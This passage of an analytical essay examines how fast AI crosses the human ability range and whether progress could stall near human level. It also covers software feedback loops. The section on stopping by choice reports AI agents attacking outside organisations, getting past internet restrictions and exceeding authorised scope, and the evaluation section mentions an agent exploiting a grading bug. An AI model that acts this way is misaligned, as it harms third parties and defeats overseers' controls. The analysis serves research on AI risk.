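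In StarCraft, a computer strategy game, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings (Korzekwa, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*), which leaves part of the human range uncrossed. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) largely accepts the complaint that AlphaStar won because it could control its units faster and more precisely than any person, an advantage that had little to do with strategy.

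ImageNet is the only quick crossing in the table, partly because the human range is so short. A system gets five guesses at the category of each picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the bottom of the range on five people, who got between 74% and 89% right, and the top on one annotator who had practised and got about 95% right. Nobody trains for years to become the world's best at sorting these pictures, and if people did, the top might be higher and the crossing longer.

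Whether progress appears to speed up or slow down can depend on how it is measured. The best error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. In percentage points, progress slowed from about 6.5 a year to 3.6. Proportionally, it sped up, with the error rate shrinking by a factor of about 1.36 a year in the earlier period and 1.5 in the later one. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) originally described image recognition as slowing down and then withdrew the claim for this reason.

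### How long people remained useful in chess

The table treats the best human as someone working alone. In chess, though, people could still improve the machines' play for several years after the machines had surpassed them. In eight "freestyle" tournaments from 2005 to 2008, players could consult any program they liked. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that human-machine teams consistently finished first, although the programs were already superhuman. The human could notice when two programs' analyses differed and have both search deeper, or remember which program misjudged a certain kind of position.

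The advantage was less clear in the quality of the moves. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later, stronger program to grade games from those years. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the moves the program rated best, 85 came from freestyle events. But the teams' mistakes were, on average, slightly larger than those of computers playing alone.

How long teams of humans and chess programs kept an advantage over programs alone depended on the time limit. According to the economist Tyler Cowen in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the best teams beat the best programs at ninety minutes a game in about 2008. By 2013, some players thought that people no longer helped at that speed, though they still did at one day per move. At one minute a game, people had been useless for some time. By 2024, according to Marginal Revolution's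 *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, a program had also taken over the remaining job of choosing between programs. The writer Gwern, quoted in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), estimated that teams were useful for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go.

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated human-AI chess teams to find out why people stop being useful. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a human, with Leela, which had learned only from its own games. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, Maia alone averaged 0.40 against a common opponent and Leela 0.35. Adding a third program that learned when to use each one's moves raised the team's average to 0.54. With much stronger versions of Leela, no such program could improve on Leela alone. But an oracle, which could simulate how the game would continue, still found moves where Maia was right, despite being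 the weaker player.

People overseeing a much more capable AI might similarly raise some correct objections but have no reliable way to tell which ones were correct. Overseeing a system slightly better than the best human looks more promising, especially if the overseers have time and a second AI to consult. AISafety.info cites chess and Go as cases where AI went from matching the best players to no longer benefiting from human input in just years. That interval is shorter than the crossing times in the table, and it matters more for plans to contain AI that rely on human judgement.

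### Mathematics and long tasks since 2023

AI has moved through much of the human range in mathematics in about three years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school contest. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and early in 2026 they were solving Paul Erdős's open problems, though perhaps only ones nobody had seriously attempted. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which Patel writes took the AI 88 hours. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each.

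It is too early to treat the problem as solved, as Patel does. OpenAI warned that any of its model's results not in a computer-checkable form could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The Clay Institute requires publication and two years of general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers awarding a prize, so the proof cannot meet those conditions before late 2028. Even without this proof, AI has gone from school contests to publishable research in about two years, though mainly by proving results rather than developing new theories.

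Scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics test by the research group Epoch AI, have risen similarly steeply. When its hardest section, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 42 out of 43, and later solved a problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43 in June 2026, when Epoch AI revised FrontierMath to deal with errors in 42% of all its problems. The two scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but the revision cannot explain most of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and the early model had solved only sound ones, it would still have solved less than 9% of the sound problems.

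AI systems have improved at long tasks faster than the tests used to measure them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Joel Becker of METR had already said he was "increasingly nervous" about an earlier measurement with a very wide margin of error, according to Coast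 FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

A time horizon also doesn't show where a model falls in the human range. A model with a 16-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person 16 hours. The person usually has better odds, and a business could not run on a system that failed half the time.

The time AI took to cross the human range is harder to establish for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. By mid-2026, then, AI was more persuasive than some very good human persuaders. Working out how long the crossing took would also require knowing when AI first became as persuasive as a weak human speaker.

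### From a test score to the human range

Dating when AI crossed the human range in a skill requires giving weak, average and excellent performers the same problems as the machine. A full score on a test is not enough, because the test may be far too easy to challenge the best humans or, like FrontierMath, far too hard for most people. Researchers often leave out weaker performers. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to measure crossing times, changed course partly because some programs had been compared only with experts.

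*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* is the most useful attempt to add people to the scale. It combines many technical and scientific tests into one measure, on which the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant field in 2025. It estimates that the average person scores 0.55, the expert 2.54 and the top performer 4.53, which puts the expert halfway between the other two. AI covered the lower half of that range in about two and a half years, so at an even pace it would cross the whole range in about five years and reach the top around late 2027. The strongest model in the analysis is GPT-5, at 2.81, and developers have since released much better ones. The ordering of human groups holds only when the analysis leaves out tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, which are the tests most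 likely to reveal a gap between the two.

AI can also perform worse in practice than in tests. In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar damages the back of the eye, and specialists diagnose it from photographs. Johnson estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that programs took about ten years to go from just below specialist level to slightly above it, although the dates given run from 1996 to 2016. In 2016 Google's program caught 97.5% of cases and correctly cleared 93.4% of healthy eyes, performing about as well as the eight specialists in the same study. But when researchers later ran seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans' clinics, individual algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases. Most did no better than human graders, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

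These comparisons cover a biased sample of human skills. One commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that people only arrange contests that either side could win, so nobody has pitted a human against a computer at compiling a spreadsheet or charming voters. This makes slow crossings look more common than they are, because the comparisons rarely include skills in which machines passed humans almost at once, such as arithmetic. Modern benchmarks have a different bias, towards questions with answers that a program can check, and developers can train models on such questions very effectively.

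AI has progressed much more slowly at driving than at mathematics. In 2017 Alexander thought that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst and best human drivers. They had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or with animals that ran into the road, so their overall level was an average of skills far above the human range and skills below it. Driverless taxis have since begun to carry passengers in some cities, which is a narrower job than driving anywhere in any weather. Robotic grasping was further behind. AI Impacts cites an old estimate by the engineer Aaron Dollar that it had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level in twenty years.

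AI reaches human level in every field only when its slowest skill does, so crossing the human range quickly in mathematics is little evidence of when that will happen. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assumptions about ability on others.

Progress across the economy looks steadier than progress in mathematics. Neil Thompson, Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT studied thousands of real work tasks and found that AI's abilities rose smoothly rather than in sudden surges, according to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026). This does not rule out AI crossing the human range quickly in individual tasks. If AI went from useless to superhuman overnight at each of a thousand tasks, on dates spread evenly over ten years, its average ability would still rise smoothly.

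### Whether crossing times have shortened

AI took two to five decades to cross the human range in the older games, but it has gone from average to expert on technical tests in under three years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began rising faster in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

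AI seems to be crossing the human range faster partly because the comparison counts only completed crossings. If AI entered the human range in a skill in 2012 and has already passed the top, the crossing must have taken less than fifteen years. A crossing that began at the same time but will take forty years is unfinished and so left out, while equally slow crossings that began in the 1950s are complete and counted. A fair comparison has to include unfinished crossings, such as driving and robotics.

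Faster growth in compute could also shorten crossings, even if the human range is no narrower. If hardware doubled in power every two years, chess programs had about 25 doublings between 1957 and 2006. At Grace's estimate of 30 to 60 points per doubling, these account for only 750 to 1,500 of the 2,100 points, so better programming or larger budgets must have supplied the rest. The compute in the largest AI training runs has recently grown fourfold a year, which is two doublings. At that rate, 25 doublings would take about twelve years instead of fifty.

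Two rough estimates directly relate compute to differences in human ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more calculation, moves an AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the members of a profession. This is a guess about systems already near the top of the human range. If the same rate held across the whole range, crossing six standard deviations would take a 100,000-fold increase. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a forum post, estimates that the same span would take close to a hundredfold increase. If the trends that Genewein and colleagues describe continued, effective compute would grow tenfold a year, and the crossing would take about five years by Redwood's estimate and about two by the forum post's.

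## Reasons progress might stop, or be stopped, near human level

Estimates of how long AI will take to cross the human range assume that it keeps improving once it enters that range. If something stopped it there, the comparison with misaligned people could hold for decades. But the obstacle would have to take effect near human level. Stopping well below that level would only postpone the question, and the comparison would no longer hold if AI got far above it before stopping.

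### The case that human level is nothing special

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided Good's argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human before long.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI of that kind, superintelligence will follow soon after.

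He suggests that a superintelligence would be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", his term for things that would keep people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers supports the first premise in two ways. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. The third premise is Good's reasoning, and it fails if returns to research diminish too quickly.

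A stop at human level would contradict the second premise. Chalmers's argument for that premise relies on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. If programming or machine learning produces the first human-level AI, extending the same method should produce a more intelligent one.

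To reject Chalmers's argument, someone would have to hold that humans are about as intelligent as anything can be, that there is no easy way to get from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, or that humans happen to be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers finds these claims implausible but doesn't rule them out. However, he uses "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. AI could therefore take thirty years to get from the average human's level to that of the most intelligent human without contradicting him, so his argument is better evidence against AI stopping permanently at human level than against it staying there for a long time.

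Google DeepMind's safety researchers make a similar assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They expect AI to keep improving at a task after it equals the best human, with no "human ceiling". AI has already passed the best humans at chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, often by methods quite unlike human ones, and AI systems are becoming more general. The researchers also looked for a principled argument that AI would stop at human level and found none, which they admit is "somewhat anecdotal" evidence. All their examples of superhuman performance come from tasks with a clear measure of success, so they leave open what happens on tasks without one.

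Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count collectives of AI systems as well as single ones. They draw partly on a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could generate, giving simpler tasks more weight. No computer could run the best possible agent by this measure, called AIXI, but programs can approximate it more closely as they get more compute. The human level has no special place in the mathematics. Progress beyond it could still take a lot of compute, because the simplest of these programs need very rapidly growing amounts to make steady gains.

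### Learning from human examples

Language models begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. A model that did this perfectly would write just as people do, mistakes included. Imitation therefore seems to have the same weakness as brain emulation, because improving either one only brings the copy closer to the human original.

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people it learns from. They trained small language models on records of online games, leaving out every player above a certain rating, and did not give the models the rules or show them a board. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and models trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

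A model trained on human games can play better than the people it learned from because people make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% split evenly among six bad ones. A model trained on these players learns to give the best move a probability of 40% and each bad move 10%. If it picks moves at random with these probabilities, it plays like a typical member of the group. If it always picks the most likely move, it makes the players' most common choice, which is the best move, even though most of the players chose a bad one.

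Engineers can lower a setting called temperature to make a model favour its likeliest answer. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in an idealised case, a model that samples answers in proportion to how often it has seen them can't beat its best teacher, because its expected result is the average of all the teachers' results. The chess models surpassed their teachers only at low temperature. Much of the gain came from large improvements in relatively few positions, which makes sense if weak players mostly lose by playing reasonably and then making one blunder.

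As with teams of copies, voting fails when the errors are shared. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, the most likely move is the one that falls into it. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random errors explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not all of the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. The 1500 model's training games also had less variety of moves in common positions.

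*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the same effect with invented facts about fictional people and places. In one test, a hundred simulated experts each got only 20% of the facts right and made their errors independently. A model trained on what they wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Models could also do well when each expert knew only a small part of the subject, as long as the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. This is roughly how one chatbot can discuss both cryptography and Dostoevsky, and it is a simple way for claim A to hold.

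A model may also be able to combine what different people know. If one expert knows who founded a town and another knows where that person was born, a model trained on text from both could name the birthplace of the town's founder, which neither expert could do alone.

How far a model can surpass its teachers by pooling their answers depends on how much the teachers differ. Leading experts in a field have often read the same books and learned the same assumptions, so a vote among them may remove few errors. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. If developers could train AI only to imitate people, it might well level off not far above the best people in each field.

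Developers can also train models with rewards, which don't depend on how well people perform. In each position, AlphaZero's network suggested promising moves, and a search looked ahead from them to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to suggest the moves the search preferred, and the improved network guided the next search. This training used no human games, so human skill didn't limit it. Similarly, language models now attempt a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and further training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct ones. That is probably a large part of why their math scores have risen so quickly.

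### Tasks without checkable answers

Training with rewards requires some way to tell good work from bad. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that nobody knows how to score some important work, even in mathematics. Computers took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and later most symbolic manipulation, such as solving equations, and AI is now taking over proof. But mathematicians also have to decide what to prove. More statements would fit on a single line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could settle each one in a microsecond would not get past the trivial ones before the stars burned out.

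People somehow find good questions while considering very few of the bad ones. Ord argues that there is no good test of this skill, so there is no good reward for teaching it to an AI. He values inventing new fields even more. Probability theory, for example, gave mathematicians new questions to ask, and nothing fundamental prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing it.

Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether current systems can choose good questions, and he accepts that AI may learn to do this very soon. His essay therefore gives a reason to doubt that a machine that proves theorems has reached human level in mathematics as a whole, but no reason to expect progress to stop once a machine does reach that level.

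Patel replies that AI research needs this skill less than mathematics does. A mathematician cares about an obscure conjecture mainly because it might lead to a new theory. An AI company wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better, and it can usually find out by trying. Testing huge numbers of ordinary ideas would therefore be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. This argument is convincing for changes that make training cheaper, but less so for changes meant to improve a model's judgement, because the company then needs a test of judgement to know whether a change worked. Chalmers raised the related possibility that machines might become ever better at programming without improving much at anything else.

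When no program can check an answer, developers usually ask people to judge it, but human judgement becomes less reliable once answers reach about human level. A good lawyer can recognise advice somewhat better than her own, but she can't reliably grade advice she doesn't understand. Genewein and colleagues consider it a serious possibility that poor evaluation will slow AI progress. Automatic marking can also go wrong. In an experiment they describe, agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and some others copied it. Training a model on those marks would have taught it to cheat.

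This is one of the technical obstacles most likely to take effect near human level. It would probably slow progress rather than stop it, because people can often judge results even when they can't judge the reasoning behind them. For example, they can see whether a patient recovers or a company makes money. But these results take time and depend partly on luck, so AI might improve much more gradually at medicine or management than at mathematics.

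### Whether AI can form new concepts

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposes a deeper limit called the abstraction barrier. People had to extract concepts such as force from raw experience before they could put them into words, and AI systems learn from the words. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts unless something that has experiences connects its symbols to the physical world. If he is right, AI could recombine human ideas with superhuman speed and memory but would never get beyond those ideas.

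Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models get, where the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the model, but no individual in 1600 could have arrived at general relativity either. That took three centuries and a great many scientists, who built instruments and did experiments. A fairer test would be whether the model, given the same apparatus, could take one step that a gifted person of the time took, such as working out how falling bodies accelerate. Ord's history of geometry suggests how rare such steps are. He writes that someone could have explained higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought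 of it for two thousand years. Almost no competent mathematicians start a new field, so an AI that couldn't start one might still match most of them.

If the barrier is real, it would limit individual systems to about the level of the best human thinkers. Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of such systems could still go far beyond people. They also suggest that AI might get past the barrier by learning from direct interaction with the world. It would then have to test its new concepts by experiment, so Kelly's objection to "thinkism" would apply.

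### Shortages of data, energy and money

AI progress also depends on inputs that might run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade. Models can generate more text, but a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to stagnate or get worse. Results are better if the model uses extra compute to improve its answers and then trains on the best of them, much as AlphaZero did. Simulations can provide more data where developers can build realistic ones.

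In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published the most detailed study of the other limits, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* summarises. They examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. A run would then use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It would need the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips and data centres that draw 1 to 5 gigawatts. The researchers concluded that power, chips and data would probably suffice. Each step of training takes a minimum time however many chips work on it, but they found that such a run could still finish in time.

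Someone would also have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies might think this worthwhile, because wages and other payments for labour make up more than half of the world's output. But spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and that can't go on for long, because five years at that rate would multiply it almost a hundredfold.

Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year. Effective compute would then take about eighteen months to grow tenfold, instead of a year. This assumes that algorithms would improve as quickly without growing budgets for experiments, which they might not.

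A shortage would also hold AI near human level only by coincidence, if it became severe during the few years when AI was crossing the human range. Even then, the number of copies could keep rising. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year, which would turn a thousand human-level instances into more than 15 million in three years.

### If current methods never reach human level

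Some researchers doubt that today's methods will reach human level. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a machine needs to learn how the physical world behaves, largely by observing it as infants do, and to plan with that knowledge.

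Genewein and colleagues list several weaknesses that might be permanent. Models state falsehoods confidently, partly because their training text doesn't show how uncertain its writers should have been. Instructions hidden in a document can take control of them, and they still have trouble with continual learning and very long tasks. Many of these weaknesses have become less severe with each generation of models, as developers added training with rewards, tools and written reasoning to the original method. The method may therefore gradually become something LeCun would no longer call a language model, without ever clearly failing.

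If LeCun is right, human-level AI will arrive later than many people expect, but how long it stays at human level will depend on the method used to build it, not on when it arrives. A machine that learned about the world from observation would probably be extendible in Chalmers's sense, because its designers could give it more to observe or improve how it learned.

A new method might even cross the human range faster than language models have. Its inventors would already have access to enormous data centres and capable AI assistants, so they could go from a small experiment to a very large system within a few years. But Google DeepMind's safety researchers point out that companies have built their hardware and trained their staff for current methods, and a different method might use both less efficiently. The researchers also know of no alternative that is close to competing.

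Language models could also remain the best AI available and still have serious gaps in their abilities. They would then surpass people in mathematics and programming but never reach human level in every field. Claims A and B would not apply to them, because both concern an AI that has reached that level. The models still wouldn't resemble misaligned people, since no person combines such strengths with such weaknesses.

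### Stopping by choice

Chalmers thought that if anything stopped progress, it would most likely be a decision by people or machines not to build something more intelligent. Salib argues that a misaligned AI would fear its successor, which would give it a reason not to build one. In 2026, some of the people who build AI also began to argue for slowing down.

The first pauses came after companies failed to control their AI models. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after discovering that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to *Improving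 our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for others. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment.

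The results so far are mixed. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

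President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The safety accord he and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Patel reports that in November, after three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

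None of these measures set a limit on how capable AI could become. The companies paused because agents had escaped their controls, and they planned to continue once the controls were better. A developer that shelves a release still has the model and can use it for research.

Holding AI at a chosen level would be much harder than pausing its development. Someone would first have to measure the level, which is difficult because AI is far better at some skills than others and quickly outgrows the tests. A limit on compute is easier to enforce, but it becomes weaker every year as algorithms improve. If governments capped training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap after five years would achieve as much as one 243 times larger would have at the start. To keep ability constant, governments would have to cut the cap by two thirds every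 year. They would also have to control changes made after training, which can raise ability too. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, more than doubled its scores with the same weights.

Stopping progress would also require nearly every capable developer to comply, and each has a reason not to. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Countries face the same problem. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether their government would try to prevent human-level AI. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Genewein and colleagues add that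 developers might move to countries with weaker rules.

Genewein and colleagues think a large and visible enough accident could make further scaling politically or legally impossible, even if it was still technically feasible. Agreement between the United States and China would matter most. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But a halt after an accident would leave AI with whatever abilities it had at the time, probably far above people in some skills and below them in others. Unless the halt also covered the use of existing models, their owners could keep making them cheaper, faster and more numerous.

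## How fast automated AI research could carry systems past human level

If nothing stops AI at human level, how long it stays near that level depends largely on who does the research. Human researchers take decades to train, and companies already compete for the few good ones. Once AI systems can do the same work, every improvement in AI also adds to the research workforce, which may bring the next improvement sooner. I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965 but did not estimate its speed. Economists' models of research allow a rough estimate, and in 2026 outside researchers tried to measure how much AI was already speeding up progress inside one leading company.

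### The feedback loop

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

1. Better AI supplies more research labour. A more capable model can do harder tasks, and a more efficient one lets the same chips run more copies.
2. More labour adds to total research effort, though only a little if researchers spend most of their time waiting for computers to test their ideas.
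3. More effort produces better AI, which supplies still more labour.

He asks whether the loop would speed up even if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Chips and factories take years to build, so an acceleration over a few months would have to come mainly from software. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of the same problem in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR announced in July 2026, and ask whether the feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

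### How the doublings add up

The simplest version of the model that Davidson and his colleagues at the research group Forethought use needs only two quantities. *A* is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. *X* is all the research effort that anyone has put into the software so far. They are related by

*A* = *X*^*r*,

where *r* is the returns to research, the number of times that efficiency doubles when total effort to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort to date makes the software four times as efficient. The model also assumes that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast.

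To double efficiency, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before, but a workforce twice as large supplies it. Dividing the first number by the second gives

length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

When *r* is 1, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes the same amount of time. Doublings get shorter when *r* is above 1 and longer when it is below 1.

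Suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes four months. This is faster than the recent trend, since the threefold annual improvement that Genewein and colleagues cite is a doubling every seven and a half months. The results depend heavily on *r*:

| *r* | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for a 100,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 days | 13 months | 14 months |
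| 1.2 | 6 weeks | 25 months | 31 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 40 months | 5½ years |
| 0.7 | nearly 5 years | 18 years | 133 years |

All these times scale with the first doubling. If it took eight months, they would be twice as long.

The last column uses Redwood Research's guess that crossing six standard deviations of human ability takes a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute. A skill that starts at the bottom of the human range when automated research begins, and improves with better software as Redwood expects, would reach the top in a little over a year at *r* = 2 and in 133 years at *r* = 0.7. If a hundredfold increase is enough, as the forum post estimates, the slowest case would take six years. The 133-year figure is not a forecast, because chips would also improve over such a long period.

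Redwood guesses that ten doublings of an AI's efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain, would raise its ability by about 3.6 standard deviations. That would take it from the middle of a profession to a level that about one member in 6,000 reaches. Its owners could instead use the gain to run about a thousand times as many copies at the original level. The model doesn't cover how they would divide the gain between ability and copies.

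At *r* = 2 the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into less than fourteen months. Genewein and colleagues call this growth hyperbolic, because the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They note that frictions in any real system slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, which produces an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows when the frictions would take effect in AI research. The table therefore describes at most an early stretch of the curve, though even that could be enough to carry systems beyond comparison with individual people.

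### Estimates of the returns to research

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated *r* for several kinds of software, including about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought an explosion was about 60% likely to fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, but only about 20% likely to fit more than ten.

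An *r* between 0.4 and 3.6 could mean anything from an acceleration that ends quickly to a runaway. The range is wide because *r* is a ratio of two growth rates, both hard to measure. Besides the threefold annual improvement in algorithms, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of a sixfold one. A threefold improvement is 1.6 doublings a year, and a sixfold improvement is 2.6. If total research effort doubled every year, *r* would equal those numbers. If effort doubled every six months, *r* would be half as large, at 0.8 or 1.3.

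Effort is harder to measure. Researchers often count people, such as those who have published papers, but a company's best engineer may contribute more than a hundred average ones. The supply of computers for experiments also grew rapidly while these people were working. If much of the progress came from the added computers, crediting it to the people makes the estimate of *r* too high for a future in which labour grows but the supply of computers does not.

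Most estimates of efficiency track how much less compute a model needs to match an old score, but an AI that goes beyond human level has to do things no earlier model could do. Improvements that add new abilities could be harder or easier to find than those that save compute. Davidson also considers that much progress may depend on algorithms whose benefits appear only in very large training runs. If so, progress would slow once developers could no longer make the runs bigger.

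Even a good estimate of *r* would describe only the period its data came from. Researchers presumably find the easy improvements first, so *r* could start well above 1 and later fall below 1. AI might then pass human level quickly and slow down afterwards.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that ideas get harder to find. He relies on economic research such as *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed that keeping up the usual rate of progress in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points out that growth stops when any one essential input runs short, and that physical limits eventually end all growth. He thinks the prediction of sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary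 evidence.

Progress in chips has taken more and more research effort, but this does not show that *r* is below 1. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. That puts *r* at about 5, even though ideas had become much harder to find. This estimate is probably too high, because it credits researchers with gains that also needed expensive factories. Harder ideas stop progress from accelerating only if the difficulty grows faster than the research workforce.

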